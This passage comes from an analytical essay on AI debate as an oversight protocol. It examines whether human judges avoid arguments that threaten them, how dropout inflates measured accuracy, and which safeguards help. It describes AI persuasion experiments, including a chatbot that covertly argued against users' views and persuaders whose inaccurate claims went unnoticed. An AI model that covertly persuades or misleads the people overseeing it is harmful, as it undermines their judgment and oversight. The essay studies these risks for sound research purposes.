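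The claims were also seldom threatening. Some of those about COVID-19 touched on political convictions, such as whether hydroxychloroquine helps hospital patients, but others, such as whether men develop more antibodies than women, would upset hardly anyone. Before the debates, skeptics' answers were nearly as accurate as those of mainstream judges (62.0% and 64.2%), which suggests that judgments of most claims did not depend on a judge's broader view of the pandemic. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar subjects that would distress few people, such as the United States' former ban on supersonic passenger flights.

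The experiments count against the strongest form of the worry, that people who start out wrong will generally refuse to consider the other side. In debates run by Rahman and colleagues, judges who began with a wrong answer corrected it in about 45% of sessions, and about 35% of such judges did so in Carro and colleagues' debates. But more than half stayed wrong in both studies. Some may have read carefully and remained unconvinced, while others may have discounted what they read or skimmed it.

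In the COVID-19 debates, judges who were wrong were harder to correct when they were confident. Those who had rated their confidence above 70 changed to the right answer in 33% of sessions, compared with 62% for those below 40. These figures don't show whether confident judges reasonably needed more evidence to change their minds or didn't bother to read arguments they were sure were wrong.

### People who talk to AI systems that argue against them

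Experiments on persuasion provide more evidence about whether people stay engaged. In these experiments, an AI system tries to change a person's mind, and no second system takes the person's side. Political scientists distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. People who avoid a message don't receive it, while people who discount it receive it but don't accept it.

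*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a recent set of experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four studies, the conversations were about British policy. People could leave after two exchanges and still give a final opinion, but the median conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. Of those who at first opposed the position the AI system defended, 48% supported it afterwards, compared with 24% to 34% when the persuader was human.

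Only 3.5 to 5.0% of people failed to give a final opinion, but these figures leave out some disengaged people, because the researchers had already excluded anyone who left before the conversation began or whom an automated screening step flagged as not engaging. The researchers also checked whether dropout could explain why AI systems were more persuasive than humans. The AI systems were still more persuasive when the researchers assumed that the missing people differed from the rest in the way least favorable to that result.

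Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so the experiments do not show how people react to an argument they know an AI system wrote. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people who thought an AI system had written an opposing message were more receptive to it than people who thought a person had. They were also more willing to look for more information about the other side's arguments. If judges react the same way, they may find an unwelcome argument easier to read because no human opponent is making it.

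A judge who stays engaged can still believe a false argument and reach the wrong verdict, which is why debates have a second debater. In the British conversations, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

All of these people had also agreed to take part in conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared an assigned conversation with something closer to ordinary use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which the system openly tried to persuade them.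 Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21.

The open conversation shows that people who are given an opposing case will often respond to it. The weak effect of the quiet version is harder to interpret, because people may have ignored the arguments or changed the subject, but many may also have had little reason to discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The abstract gives no dropout rate, which matters in an eight-week study. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

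Perhaps few people would choose such a conversation. According to a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI system. The figure is secondhand, and most of the rest were probably uninterested or busy rather than afraid of what they might hear. But it shows that volunteers for persuasion studies may be very different from the average person. An employer can require a judge to open a debate, and she is then more like the participants in the experiments.

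### How dropout can make a debate look better than it is

Suppose that 100 people judge a debate and 50 of them start out wrong. Reading the debate corrects 40% of those 50 and misleads 10% of the others. These rates are invented, but they are close to the real ones, which were about 35% and 11% in the debates run by Carro and colleagues and 45% and 15% in those run by Rahman and colleagues. Now suppose that 20 of the judges who start out wrong find the correct argument threatening and do not read it.

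| What happens | Judges counted | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads | 100 | 45 + 20 = 65 | 65% |
| The 20 don't read and keep their verdicts | 100 | 45 + 12 = 57 | 57% |
| The 20 withdraw and the researcher drops them | 80 | 45 + 12 = 57 | 71% |

The same 57 people give a correct verdict in the second and third cases. Leaving out the other 20 raises the apparent accuracy by 14 points, which makes the debate look more successful than it would have been if everyone had read it.

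A researcher can detect this by comparing the judges who finish with everyone who started. In the third case, 50 of the 80 remaining judges (62.5%) were right before the debate, compared with 50% of the original group. A gap like this suggests that people who were wrong have left. She can also report the range in which the true accuracy must lie, from 57% if all 20 missing judges are counted as wrong to 77% if they are all counted as right.

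A similar adjustment gives a rough estimate of how much exclusions could matter in a real experiment. Carro and colleagues excluded 27% of participants overall. If the rate was the same in the main debate condition, they excluded about 33 people from it. If those 33 had been included, had started out as accurate as the others, and had all kept their first answers, accuracy after the debate would have been about 53% instead of 57.6%, and the improvement would have been 12 points instead of 16. The difference would be smaller if some of the 33 had read the debate properly and were removed at random.

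### A study that would settle the question

To find out whether threat makes judges disengage, researchers need to change how threatening a debate is without changing anything else about it. They could recruit people from two occupations, such as translators and bookkeepers, and pay them to judge debates. Each debate would be about whether AI systems had beaten professionals at a particular task in a published test. The researchers would know the answer and the judges would not.

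1. At least two weeks beforehand, every judge fills in an avoidance scale about AI and her own job. A scale on a broader subject would be less likely to predict what she does.
2. The researchers assign each judge at random to a debate about her own occupation or about the other one. A debate about translators threatens translators but not bookkeepers, so a dull or badly written argument cannot explain a difference between them.
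3. The unwelcome answer is correct in half of the debates, and the order of the arguments is random.
4. A button lets judges skip the rest of any argument without losing pay. Those who use it must wait until the reading time is over, so they gain nothing by skipping except not having to read.
5. The website records how long each argument stays on the screen and how far the judge scrolls. A short quiz then covers both sides.
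6. The analysis includes every judge who received an assignment. If someone withdraws, the researchers count her first answer as her verdict and also report the range of possible results.

The fourth step, which borrows from the economists' definition of avoidance, would make judges skip less often than they would in a real job, where skipping lets them finish early. The researchers could measure this difference by letting some judges move on as soon as they skip.

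If judges avoid threatening arguments, translators will skip the unwelcome argument more often in debates about translators than in debates about bookkeepers. They should also make most of their errors in debates where the unwelcome answer is correct. As in the comparison of smokers and nonsmokers, skipping equally often in both kinds of debate would suggest boredom or fatigue, while this pattern of errors without extra skipping would suggest that translators read the unwelcome argument but gave it too little weight.

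The study would need to be larger than the existing ones. If 5% of judges skip the argument when it concerns someone else's occupation and 10% skip it when it concerns their own, the researchers would need about 430 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 5% and 8%, they would need more than 1,000 in each. A smaller study could miss a real difference, so it would not be reassuring if it found none.

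Adding a consultancy condition would show whether more judges disengage when one system contradicts them than when two systems contradict each other. The study should also include people who evaluate AI systems for a living, since they may be more used to unwelcome arguments than Prolific participants are, or more practiced at skimming.

### Safeguards for judges

The opposing debater is the safeguard with the most support. In both experiments, accuracy rose after debates but not after consultancy. This is evidence that a second debater helps people who read, but not that it makes more people read.

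Experiments by Dorison and colleagues provide some direct support for telling people that opposing views feel less bad than they expect. A short practice debate might teach a judge the same thing, but nobody seems to have tried it. Self-affirmation has weaker support, because it worked in the laboratory but not in the experiment in Senegal.

Using several judges may help a little. Carro and colleagues sorted judges into groups of three and counted each group's majority vote. The groups were right 62.5% of the time after debates, or 65.3% when more confident judges had more weight, compared with about 61% for individual judges. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

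A panel also cannot fully restore the accuracy lost in the invented example. If each of three judges independently has a 57% chance of being right, their majority will be right about 60% of the time, still below the 65% that a single judge would reach if everyone read. The gain is smaller if the judges share the same fear, as three translators might. Panels should therefore mix people who have a personal stake in the answer with people who do not.

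Excluding judges because of their beliefs has little support. Skeptics and mainstream judges were about equally accurate after debates, and choosing only judges who already hold the accepted view would remove the people most likely to notice when that view is wrong.

The evidence that shorter arguments reduce fatigue is poor, though the idea is plausible. In the persuasion experiments, AI systems normally wrote replies of nearly 300 words. When the researchers limited one group's replies to about 55 words and slowed them to human speed, people stayed for almost the same number of exchanges (6.4 compared with 6.5). The shorter messages were also less persuasive, which would be a drawback if the argument were correct.

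Requiring judges to reply to each side, quizzing them on both arguments and recording their reading time are sensible precautions. The debate experiments used some of these measures but did not compare judges with and without them, so their effect on disengagement is unknown. A supervisor can at least use a reply to see which argument a judge ignored. But judges may learn to get around the measures by leaving the page open and writing vague replies, and a judge who resents having to read an argument may discount it.

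A judge who finds a subject too distressing should be able to pass the debate to someone else, as a juror can ask to be excused. This is fair to the judge and probably better than getting a verdict from someone who has not read the arguments. But the organizer should record who withdrew, from which debate, and what they believed beforehand. If every smoker withdraws from the debates about smoking, only nonsmokers will judge them, and the organizer needs to know that before treating their verdicts as the view of the whole panel.
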